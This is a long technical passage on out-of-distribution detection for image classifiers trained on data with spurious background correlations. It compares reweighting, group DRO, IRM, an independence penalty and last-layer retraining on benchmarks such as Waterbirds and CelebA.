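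Invariant training can fail because some combination of the nuisance features may have the same relationship to the label in every environment. Suppose there are two nuisance features with variance 1. In one environment, the first has a mean of 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, while the second is noise. In the other environment, the roles are swapped. Neither feature predicts the label in both environments, but their sum does, because it has a mean of ±1 and a variance of 2 in each. A classifier that uses this sum as well as the bird satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower loss than one that uses the bird alone, so training favours it.

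In general, the classifier needs a direction p in the space of nuisance features such that

$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

with the same positive β throughout. This is one linear equation per environment, with one unknown per nuisance dimension. If there are no more environments than dimensions and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, a solution always exists. Backgrounds in photographs vary in a great many ways, so two environments, or even twenty, would normally be too few to rule out such a direction.

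For an unknown object that gives no evidence about the bird's class, the classifier's probability for class 1 is then

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(2\beta\, p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

where σ without a subscript is the logistic function and η is the share of class 1 in the training data. Since the nuisance term can take any value, some OOD input reaches any chosen level of confidence below 100%. This is the theorem.

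The theorem gives no estimate of how common these inputs are. In the example with two nuisance features and equal classes, the log-odds for a boat are the sum of its nuisance features. Confidence of at least 95% requires a sum of at least 2.94 in either direction, which about 9% of boats would have if they appeared on the same backgrounds as the birds. Confidence of 99.99% requires a sum of 9.2, almost six standard deviations from the average for either class. No training photograph would have a background like that, so the boat would hardly count as a shared-nuisance input.

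Detection also depends on the birds' scores. If the semantic feature alone is enough to identify 98% of birds correctly, most birds get far more confident answers than the boats do, and the AUROC of MSP is about 97%. If that accuracy is only 84%, the AUROC falls to about 78%. The theorem holds in both cases. In both, a classifier that ignored the background would give every boat a probability of 0.5 and reach an AUROC of 100%.

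More environments would not necessarily help when the semantic features determine the label perfectly, as in Waterbirds. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that a classifier can then put some weight on the nuisance and still be optimal in every training environment, because a small enough weight never changes the label that the semantic features give. This can be a problem for OOD detection, since a boat has none of those semantic features and even a small weight on the nuisance can decide its label. But a small weight might also produce a low-confidence prediction, in which case MSP could still flag the boat.

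### Environments that contain only one background

On Waterbirds, the experiment that Ming and colleagues describe as empirical validation of the theorem does not match the theorem's model. The model assumes that nuisance features depend on the label within each environment. The environments in the experiment were "water" and "land", and the script that generates Waterbirds picks a random water scene for every bird assigned to water, so the water scenes behind waterbirds look, on average, like those behind landbirds. No direction among the background features predicts the label within either environment, so the theorem's shortcut does not exist there.

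Zhang and Ranganath identify a simpler reason the methods fail there. Environments defined by different nuisance values have no common support, meaning that no image could have come from both. Predicting well in one environment therefore doesn't constrain how the classifier behaves in the other.

The earlier worked example shows why this makes IRM ineffective. There, at ρ = 0.9, an ideal ERM classifier was 90% confident that a boat on water was a waterbird. If all the water images form one environment and all the land images another, waterbirds make up 90% of the water environment, so the classifier's odds are exactly right for those images. By the same reasoning, they are exactly right for the land images. The classifier is therefore the best possible one in both environments, which is all that IRM requires. REx would also leave it unchanged, since its average loss is 0.28 in each environment.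 With either method, the classifier would still be 90% confident that the boat was a waterbird.

The environments expose the spurious correlation only if the link between background and label is stronger in some than in others. For example, 60% of waterbirds might appear against water in one environment and 80% in another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests this with text classifiers, varying the gap in correlation between two training environments. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the misleading feature, and accuracy on shifted test data tended to rise as the gap widened. The experiments measured only classification, but they make it plausible that IRM would have helped more on Waterbirds if the environments had differed in this way.

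Zhang and Ranganath warn that IRM can fail even then if there are too few environments, or if they are too similar or don't overlap enough. The guarantee for reweighting requires only one training distribution.

They object to DANN for a different reason. When the environment is the background, DANN's features must carry no information about the background in the original, correlated data. The bird itself predicts the background there, so the features must also lose information about the bird. When the classes are equally common, this loss sets a minimum error rate. Waterbirds make up a share ρ of the water images and 1 − ρ of the land images, but a classifier whose features are independent of the background must predict "waterbird" equally often on both. It therefore misclassifies at least ρ − 0.5 of the images, or 20% at ρ = 0.7.

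With about 23% waterbirds, as in the original Waterbirds, the same argument gives a minimum error rate of about 12% on data like the training set. Ming and colleagues' DANN classifiers had an error rate of only 3.9%, compared with 3.4% for ERM, so their features must have kept plenty of information about the background. DANN may have lost a little information about the bird, as Zhang and Ranganath's argument predicts, but it more likely failed to improve detection because its penalty was never close to being satisfied.

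CDANN avoids that conflict, because within a single class the bird's type no longer predicts the background. Zhang and Ranganath show that its constraint is still stronger than necessary. For some families of distributions, its ideal predictor is no better than the reweighted one on any member and is worse on at least one. Like Ming and colleagues' theorem, this result proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show that it happened on Waterbirds or CelebA.

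### Which groups did group DRO protect?

Group DRO should have been the exception, since it was designed for spurious correlations, but whether it can work depends on how the groups are defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes the method as preparing the classifier for every possible mixture of the groups. If each combination of label and background is a group, the mixtures include data in which waterbirds appear mostly on land. If the groups are "water" and "land", the mixtures differ only in their share of water images. The proportion of waterbirds among those images stays fixed, so the spurious correlation remains.

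The worked example gives the losses that group DRO would see for an ideal ERM classifier under each definition:

| Groups | Loss on each group under ERM | Result of group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Water; land | 0.28; 0.28 | same classifier as ERM |
| Waterbirds on water; landbirds on land; waterbirds on land; landbirds on water | 0.10; 0.10; 1.87; 1.87 | same classifier as reweighting, with a loss of 0.56 on every group |

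When the data is divided into two groups, neither has a higher loss than the other, so group DRO has no worst group to help. When it is divided into four, the minority groups have almost nineteen times the loss of the others, and correcting this difference leads to the reweighted classifier, which is only 50% confident about the boat.

Zhang and Ranganath say that Ming and colleagues used the two-group version. They cite DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their comparison. DomainBed requires every environment to contain every class. An environment containing only waterbirds on land would break that rule, so DomainBed's version of group DRO forms groups by environment. But in their paper, Ming and colleagues define each group as a pair of label and environment, and explain that group DRO works by protecting the minority groups in which the correlation fails.

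The text may describe the intended method rather than the code that ran. A footnote credits DomainBed for "most of" the training objectives but doesn't name the exceptions, so group DRO could be one of them. Checking how the code released by Ming and colleagues builds the groups would be more reliable than arguing from either paper.

The results are only weak evidence on whether group DRO and ERM were effectively the same method. They classified known birds with almost identical accuracy, 96.63% and 96.64%, as one would expect if they were. But reweighting also left accuracy nearly unchanged at this correlation strength in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments. As evidence against, group DRO and CDANN, the two methods whose published objectives use the label together with the environment, had the two highest AUROCs on both tasks. If all five methods were equally good, the same two would lead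 on both tasks one time in ten, so this could easily be luck.

### Confidence outside the worst group

Zhang and Ranganath raise another objection that applies even with four groups. Group DRO minimizes only the worst group's loss, so once that loss stops falling, doing better on the other groups does not improve the objective. Detection requires high confidence on every group, because any known bird with a low score can be confused with an unknown object.

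Suppose the waterbirds on land include so many blurred photographs that no classifier can get their average loss below 0.5. The other three groups can then have any loss up to 0.5 without affecting group DRO's objective. A loss of 0.5 means the correct class gets a probability of about 0.61. If clear photographs of ducks on lakes get a confidence of 0.61 and an empty lake gets 0.55, it is hard to find a threshold that rejects the lake and keeps most birds. Reweighting would keep raising the ducks' confidence, because every image still contributes to its loss.

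In practice the effect should be milder. The algorithm moves weight between groups gradually, so the easier groups still influence training for some time, and they also benefit from what the network learns about the hardest group. Group DRO had the highest AUROC of the six methods on both tasks, so neglecting the other groups can at most have reduced its gain.

The worst group's size can also cause trouble. Jo and colleagues point out that a small group's training images may not represent the images the classifier will be given later. Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but not against changes within a group. Jo and colleagues' method allows for both, and allows for larger changes in smaller groups.

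Model selection may also explain why these methods helped little. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on small datasets with very strong correlations and found that settings could not be chosen reliably when the validation data had few minority examples. Ming and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training data for validation, which preserves the correlation. Choosing settings by average accuracy on such data can favour a classifier that uses the background. A shortage of minority examples was probably less of a problem for them, because at ρ = 0.7 a Waterbirds dataset of the original size would still have about 65 waterbirds on land in the validation set.

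### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most direct test would train classifiers with ERM, reweighting and both versions of group DRO on the same Waterbirds images. If the choice of groups was the problem, the two-group version should match ERM and the four-group version should approach reweighting. If group DRO neglects the easier groups, the four-group version should lower the worst group's loss but detect fewer empty scenes than reweighting, because birds on their usual backgrounds would get lower scores. The test would again need a control run with weights that only balance the classes.

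For IRM and REx, the experimenter could take a dataset with an overall ρ of 0.7 and divide it in two ways. The first would put water and land backgrounds in separate environments. The second would include both backgrounds in each of two environments, with ρ = 0.5 in one and ρ = 0.9 in the other. If a lack of common support caused the failure, detection should improve only with the second division. If it improves with neither, the theorem becomes a more credible explanation. Testing the theorem requires artificial data with a known, small number of nuisance dimensions, so that the experimenter can increase the number of environments from fewer than the number of nuisance dimensions to more.

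Each comparison would need more than four runs. If results vary between runs as much as Ming and colleagues' did on Waterbirds, about 15 runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.7 points. Using the same images and random seeds for every method could reduce that number. The experiment should report MSP as well as energy, because the theorem is about confidence. It should also report the loss on each group of birds, because otherwise a method that failed to make the classifier robust would look the same as one that succeeded but did not improve detection.

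## Removing background information from the features, and what it costs

Reweighting encourages a classifier's last layer to ignore the background, but the features can still contain detailed information about it, such as the lake behind a bird. Feature-based detection scores use these features, so Zhang and Ranganath combined reweighting with a penalty on background information in the features.

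### Why distance scores barely react to the correlation

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with ERM classifiers, detection of shared-nuisance inputs with the Mahalanobis distance stayed fairly stable as ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, unlike output-based detection. On Waterbirds, however, the distance could do worse than output-based scores even when the correlation was strong. Zohrabi and colleagues later tested more scores on Waterbirds and similarly found that raising the correlation from 50% to 90% hurt output-based methods more than feature-based ones.

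*CORE* (2026) gives a geometric reason why the two kinds of score behave differently. An output-based score depends only on the part of the features that the last layer's weights use, whereas a distance-based score depends on the whole feature space. A stronger correlation probably changes how heavily the weights rely on the background more than whether the features describe it. When Zhang and Ranganath trained a separate model to predict the background of Waterbirds images from ERM features, its AUROC was 0.92 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.93 at ρ = 0.9.

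Detection can still work when the features describe the background. If they also contain everything that separates boats from birds, a perfect model of the birds' features would reject a boat on water. The Mahalanobis distance is a much cruder model that adds up deviations over all the features, including those on which a boat on water and a bird on water do not differ.

Suppose the mean for boats is three standard deviations from the mean for birds on one feature, and all other features describe the background and have the same distribution for boats and birds. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the useful feature alone gives an AUROC of about 97%. Adding ten background features lowers it to about 85%, and adding a hundred lowers it to about 67%. The same background features would help detect a cat indoors, because many of its values would be far from the birds' values.

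Li and colleagues measured how much irrelevant features hurt OOD detection in four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated the known images from a particular set of OOD images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the OOD images to choose those directions, and in one of the networks the best directions for one set worsened detection of others. Background labels can reveal some irrelevant directions without OOD images, as long as the unknown objects will appear on familiar backgrounds.

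### Distances over all layers

Ming and colleagues tested two feature-based scores on ERM classifiers, at one correlation strength per task. The first is the Mahalanobis distance. The second uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features respond together, and flags an image whose values fall outside the range seen in training. The table compares both with the energy score.

| Task | Score | AUROC, shared-nuisance | FPR95, shared-nuisance | FPR95, new-nuisance |
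|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.9 | Energy | 86.7% | 30.5% | 7.7% |
| | Mahalanobis | 88.7% | 15.0% | 0.04% |
| | Gram | 96.9% | 4.3% | 0.05% |
| Waterbirds, ρ = 0.7 | Energy | 81.0% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| | Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| | Gram | 87.3% | 58.3% | 0.7% |
| CelebA, ρ ≈ 0.83 | Energy | 82.0% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| | Mahalanobis | 83.1% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| | Gram | 68.6% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

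Both scores made new-nuisance inputs very easy to detect but gave mixed results on shared-nuisance inputs. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis distance beat energy by 1.8 points of AUROC, which is small compared with energy's standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. Gram matrices did best on digits and birds and worst on faces. The benefit was clearest on the digits, perhaps because the network separates a 5 from a 0 well and the plain coloured backgrounds add little variation.

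Both scores combined features from all layers, so the results are not comparable with Zhang and Ranganath's last-layer distances. Early layers respond to colour and texture, which may be why the all-layer scores detected house numbers and unrelated scenes so easily.

### The joint independence penalty

With r(x) for the features and I for mutual information, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{p_\perp}\big(f(x), y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, I_{p_\perp}\big(z;\, [r(x), y]\big)$$

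The first term is the reweighted loss. The second measures how much the features and the label together reveal about the nuisance z, and λ sets how much this counts. In full,

$$I_{p_\perp}\big(z;\, [r(x), y]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\perp}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\perp(z \mid r(x), y)}{p_\perp(z)}\right]$$

The fraction compares the probability of an image's actual background, given the features and label, with how common that background is overall. If the features contain no information about the background, the two probabilities are equal and the penalty is zero. If the features fully determine the background and the two backgrounds are equally common, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. Zhang and Ranganath report results for λ = 1.

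The penalty comes from Puli and colleagues' NuRD, where it had a different purpose. Their guarantee for known classes requires that the nuisance give no further information about the label once the features are known. Features that describe only the snow behind a penguin meet this condition, because snow does not predict the animal in reweighted data. Training can get stuck on such features, but also requiring the features to be independent of the nuisance rules them out. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to the nuisance being independent of the features and label jointly, which the penalty encourages.

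### Why weaker forms of independence fail

A simpler approach would make the features independent of the background in the original data, but like DANN, it would discard information about the bird. At ρ = 0.9 and with equally common classes, a feature that records only the type of bird would have a penalty of 0.37, even though it records nothing about the background. In the reweighted data, the same feature has a penalty of zero.

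Another option is to keep the reweighting but require only marginal independence, meaning that the features alone do not predict the background. This would still allow a feature that records whether the bird and background match. In balanced data, a match is equally common on water and on land, so this feature alone does not predict the background. Combined with the type of bird, however, it determines the background exactly.

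Zhang and Ranganath use a continuous version of this idea to show how detection can fail. The label y and the nuisance z are independent numbers, both spread evenly between 0 and 1 for known inputs. Unknown inputs have the same range of z, but their y lies between −1 and 0. The network has to reduce each pair to a single feature. The feature r = y would separate known from unknown inputs perfectly, but the network might instead learn

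$$r_{\text{bad}} = \begin{cases} y+z & \text{if } y+z \le 1 \\ y+z-1 & \text{if } y+z > 1 \end{cases}$$

For any fixed z, moving y from 0 to 1 takes this feature through every value between 0 and 1 exactly once. Its distribution is therefore the same for every background, which satisfies marginal independence. For unknown inputs, y + z never exceeds 1, so the feature equals y + z, and half of these inputs get a positive value. A known input with y = 0.9 and z = 0.3 and an unknown input with y = −0.5 and z = 0.7 both get 0.2, so no detector that uses this feature can tell them apart.

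Joint independence excludes this feature because z can be recovered from the feature and y together. The joint penalty also worked better than the marginal one on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9.

Label and background are already independent in the reweighted data, so the joint penalty is zero exactly when the features carry no background information within each class. Zhang and Ranganath show in their appendix that CDANN is meant to achieve the same condition, and they recommend the penalty only for feature-based scores. Ming and colleagues tested CDANN only with the energy score, so their disappointing result doesn't show whether it would have improved distance-based detection.

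### The critic network

Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for a real network, so a second network, called the critic, estimates it. For a simple nuisance such as water or land, the critic is a small network with two hidden layers that predicts the background from the features and the label. The better it predicts, the larger the penalty on the classifier. For a complicated nuisance such as the border of an image, the critic learns to tell whether the features, label and border all belong to the same image or the border comes from another one.

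Every update to the classifier changes the features, so the critic needs more training each time. Zhang and Ranganath trained it for two epochs, or two passes through the data, between classifier updates. With batches of 64 images, the classifier would need 87 updates to go through their 5,548 CelebA training images once, and the critic would go through them 174 times. They trained the CelebA classifiers for 100 epochs. The critic is much smaller than the classifier, but they still say the procedure takes a lot of computation, and their training runs took between several minutes and several days. The critic isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow classification.

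A critic that is too simple or undertrained will underestimate how much background information the features contain, so a low penalty does not prove that this information is gone.

### Gains with the Mahalanobis distance

Zhang and Ranganath compared ERM with reweighting plus the penalty on each of their three tasks, at ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9. They plot the shared-nuisance results without listing the values, but report statistically significant improvements with the Mahalanobis distance on Waterbirds at both correlation strengths and on CelebA at ρ = 0.7. On CelebA at ρ = 0.9, the results varied too much between random seeds to show a clear gain, and performance on Colored MNIST did not improve. When they regenerated Waterbirds with other seeds, the penalty still generally helped.

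A developer has to choose the detection score before training the classifier, because the training method has to suit the score. Reweighting alone did not consistently improve detection with the Mahalanobis distance, and adding the penalty did not consistently improve detection with MSP.

Zhang and Ranganath attribute the failure on Colored MNIST to its noisy labels. Each class contains both digits in a three-to-one ratio. Suppose the only feature is 0 for a zero and 1 for a one. The class with mostly ones then has a mean of 0.75, and the other a mean of 0.25. Every known digit lies 0.25 from the nearest mean, but an unknown digit with a feature value of 0.8 lies only 0.05 away, so it looks more familiar than any zero or one. Colour can reduce this problem, because if the features followed colour at ρ = 0.9, nine tenths of each class would fall in one cluster and the class mean would lie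 much closer to it. Removing colour could therefore make the Mahalanobis distance work worse on this dataset.

This explanation is plausible, but the penalty removed little of the colour information. The table shows the AUROC of a separate model predicting the nuisance from the features at ρ = 0.9.

| Nuisance | ERM | Reweighting | Reweighting and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
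| Background on Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gender on CelebA | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Reweighting alone left the features almost as informative about the nuisance as before. The penalty removed some of that information on the photographs, but the background and gender were still quite predictable from the features. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that removing more would improve detection further. The obvious way to try this is to increase λ, but that might also remove useful information about the bird.

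The Mahalanobis distance may undo part of the removal. It rescales every direction by the spread of the training data, so shrinking a background feature to a hundredth of its size does not change the distance. A critic could easily fail to detect such a small feature, while the distance would still give it full weight. Only adding noise to the background information, or eliminating it, would reduce its influence on the score.

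The penalty also lowered classification accuracy on the balanced test set for Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, from 92.9% with reweighting alone to 88.8% with both. In the other five comparisons, accuracy changed by less than one point.

### Inputs with a new background

A classifier that ignores the background might fail to flag a cat indoors, because it can't use the unfamiliar background as a clue. Zhang and Ranganath tested this on Colored MNIST, where the training digits were red and green, using blue digits from unknown classes. For the other two tasks, they used house numbers. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

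| Task | ρ | MSP: ERM | MSP: reweighting | MSP: with penalty | Mahalanobis: ERM | Mahalanobis: reweighting | Mahalanobis: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.7 | 73.6 | 96.4 | 94.3 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 65.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.9 | 85.0 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 92.3 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 90.6 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 91.5 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
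| CelebA | 0.7 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 86.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Reweighting alone mostly maintained or improved detection with MSP. The gain on Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.9, from 85.0% to 93.2%, is only about 1.3 standard errors because the ERM results varied widely between seeds. The gain at ρ = 0.7 is more than nine standard errors. With the Mahalanobis distance, reweighting alone lowered detection on digits and birds by at most 1.2 points.

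On the photographs, the penalty reduced the AUROC of MSP by 6 to 27 points compared with reweighting alone, but raised that of the Mahalanobis distance to 100%. The largest contrast was on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, where the same classifiers scored 69.8% with MSP and 100% with the distance. The house numbers' features must have been far from those of the birds, yet the classifiers made confident predictions for many house numbers. With two classes, the softmax depends on the features along only one direction. An image can be far from every bird in the other directions without reducing the classifier's confidence, and if it is far along that one direction, the confidence rises.

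Zhang and Ranganath attribute the losses with MSP to optimisation difficulties that produced a poorer classifier. The accuracy results don't clearly support this. On Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9, the penalty lowered accuracy by only about one point but MSP's AUROC by 26 points. At ρ = 0.7, it lowered accuracy by four points and MSP's AUROC by six. The penalty may mainly damage the classifier's confidence scores rather than its predictions.

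Removing background information did not harm the distance score on photographs, possibly because the penalty applies only to training images, all of which show a bird against water or land (or, in CelebA, a man's or woman's face). The penalty does not require the network to give an unfamiliar scene the same features as a familiar one. It may even have increased the measured distance of unfamiliar images by reducing the variation among known ones.

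House numbers are also an easy test. In Ming and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments at ρ = 0.7, the energy score accepted 25.5% of house numbers, against about 43% of images from each of two sets of other scenes. Under ERM, the Mahalanobis distance already detected house numbers with an AUROC of at least 98.4%. A photograph of a dog in a snowy street would better test whether the penalty makes a bird classifier overlook new backgrounds, because it is much more like the training photographs.

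Some loss of sensitivity to backgrounds may be desirable, since a detector for unknown classes should accept a photo of a duck indoors if ducks are a known class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found that modern detectors tend instead to respond more strongly to changes in image style than to new classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but two detectors rated the photo as much less familiar. But if a system should withhold its answer whenever the classifier is likely to be wrong, a new background can be useful evidence even when the class is known.

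### Artefacts that do not resemble the target

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to worry about detectors built on features that focus on the object. It tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks of skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial parts. The skin images showed known conditions but contained an unfamiliar artefact, such as an ink mark or a colour chart. Most methods were better at detecting artefacts whose colour resembled that of the region relevant to the classifier's task. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink.

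The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. On the skin benchmarks, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's, while confidence-based methods lost 1.5. The missed artefacts mattered because purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by about 9.

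A controlled experiment with X-rays supports the explanation that the target region causes the effect. The classifiers had to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright. Anthony and colleagues added small squares to the test images and found that detection got worse by an average of 6.3 points as the squares went from bright to dark. When they trained new classifiers on images with the heart darkened, the pattern reversed.

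Colour changes in the skin images tended to lie along directions in which the training features already varied a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives such directions less weight, so it can underestimate even a large change in colour. Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. This supports removing nuisance information, but Anthony and colleagues used OOD images containing colour charts to identify those directions, then tested the removal on images with ink, whereas Zhang and Ranganath's penalty uses only labels from the training data.

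Reweighting could strengthen the effect, since a classifier that relies more on the bird might become less sensitive to anything that does not look like one. But Anthony and colleagues did not test reweighting or the independence penalty. They also chose the best layer for each kind of artefact and found that the difference between red and black ink could disappear in other layers, so the result may not hold for a last-layer distance. This could be tested directly by adding the same artefact to Waterbirds images in feather-like and water-like colours, then comparing detection under ERM, reweighting, and reweighting with the penalty.

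## When reweighting has little effect, and when groups are unknown

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a weight, so it has little effect once the losses are close to zero. A large network can eventually reach that point by fitting every training image, including those in minority groups, and gradient descent can then reach much the same classifier with or without the weights. Reweighting also requires the nuisance value of every training image, which most datasets do not record.

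### Why the weights wear off

For two classes, let m be the margin of a training image, meaning the logit of its correct class minus the other logit. The image's loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

so the weight acts like a reduction of log w in the margin. In the earlier worked example, a minority image had nine times the weight of a majority image, which is equivalent to lowering its margin by 2.2. This makes a large difference when typical margins are around 3, but hardly any when they are around 50. Once a network separates the training classes, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its logits, so the margins keep growing.

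The effect on the decision boundary is easiest to see in one dimension. Put a waterbird at x = 1 and a landbird at x = −1, and let the difference between the logits be c(x − b), where b is the boundary and c is the scale. If the waterbird has w times the landbird's weight and c is large, the loss is lowest at

$$b \approx -\frac{\log w}{2c}$$

With w = 9, the boundary is 0.22 from the midpoint when c = 5 and 0.022 from it when c = 50. As c grows, the boundary approaches the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

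Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled "dog". By the end, most of the weights had no distinguishable effect. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the random variation.)

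Byrd and Lipton also showed the networks images from eight classes that were not in the training data, such as trucks and frogs, and the weights had no lasting effect on how the networks labeled those images either. This part of the experiment is the closest to OOD detection, but they recorded which label each network chose, not how confident it was, and they weighted whole classes instead of combinations of class and background.

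Byrd and Lipton tested whether the weights had little effect only because the ideal classifier of cats and dogs is the same whatever the weights. They flipped 5% of the training labels, which makes perfect classification impossible in principle. The networks memorised the flipped labels, and the weights still made little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal explanation based on gradient descent's bias towards large margins.

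The effect of reweighting takes a long time to disappear during training. The networks' predictions began to converge only long after they had fitted every training image. BERT, a language model that developers typically fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), in theory, weights can also affect generalisation when training stops after a finite number of steps.

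### Larger models, worse minority groups

Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem with group weights in their study of overparameterisation. They trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds, using weights that balanced the groups. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, while the largest networks, which fitted the training data perfectly, misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. Average error improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who checked only the average would have chosen the larger models.

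Their explanation is that large models favour whichever solution requires less memorisation. If the background is misleading in 10% of the training images and the semantic cue in 25%, a model that follows the background has fewer exceptions to memorise. Reweighting does not change how many exceptions each cue has, but discarding majority images does, because in a balanced dataset the background is misleading half the time.

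### Early stopping and regularisation

Stopping training early keeps the margins small enough for the weights to have an effect. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, works similarly because it discourages very large logits. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it preserved part of the weights' influence. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, presumably because it does not penalise large parameters. The weights also kept some influence in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain exactly why.

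These results do not contradict the gains in OOD detection that Zhang and Ranganath reported. They trained for 30 epochs on digits and birds and 100 on faces, using a small learning rate, L2-style weight decay and networks with batch normalisation. Choosing the checkpoint by reweighted validation loss could shorten the training further. A developer who reweighted the data as they did but trained for 1,000 epochs without regularisation might see no improvement in detection.

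The regularisation strength and stopping time are therefore part of the method, and ordinary validation data are poorly suited to choosing either. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation of large models improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data that resemble the training set.

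### Discarding images instead of weighting them

The effect of subsampling does not fade in the same way, because the discarded images cannot influence the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed images of one animal, the networks' predictions shifted towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the CelebA training images and obtained a worst-group error of 15.1%. This was 10 points lower than their best reweighted model's, with a similar average error.

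For OOD detection, however, discarding images (undersampling) did not beat reweighting. Zhang and Ranganath compared the two on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9. Undersampling matched reweighting for detection with MSP but gave lower accuracy on the balanced test set. They also report that undersampling gave worse detection with the Mahalanobis distance, but they call the detection results comparable in the caption of their plot, so the difference was probably not large.

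The short, regularised training may explain why undersampling had no advantage here. If reweighting still works, discarding images only loses information. At this correlation strength, undersampling would shrink a Waterbirds dataset of the original size to about 440 images. The loss could be especially damaging for the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of a covariance matrix for the 512 features in ResNet-18's last layer. If that matrix is estimated from the same 440 images, it has no inverse without regularisation, because there are fewer images than features.

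### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) avoids most of this trade-off by learning features from all the images and using a balanced set only to weight those features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network with ERM. They then freeze its features and replace the last layer with one fitted on held-out images in which all groups are equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights on irrelevant features toward zero.

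This works because ERM networks learn about the bird even when their answers depend heavily on the background. On the original Waterbirds data, an ERM network classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly, but 93.7% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any minority images reached 94% on the grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on the normal test images. Unlike reweighting, DFR can therefore help with groups missing from the training data, as long as the held-out set includes them.

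The table gives worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. Just Train Twice (JTT) infers the minority examples from a first classifier's errors.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| JTT | validation images, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Subsampling | training and validation images | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation images | 91.4% | 88.9% |
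| DFR | validation images, for training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out that DFR has an unusual advantage on Waterbirds, because any method benefits from training on the balanced validation set. Higher worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that the background no longer matters. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced the large gain on Waterbirds and found another on skin lesions, where worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on one of the other skin groups fell significantly, and inspection of the retrained layers suggested that some unwanted features might remain.

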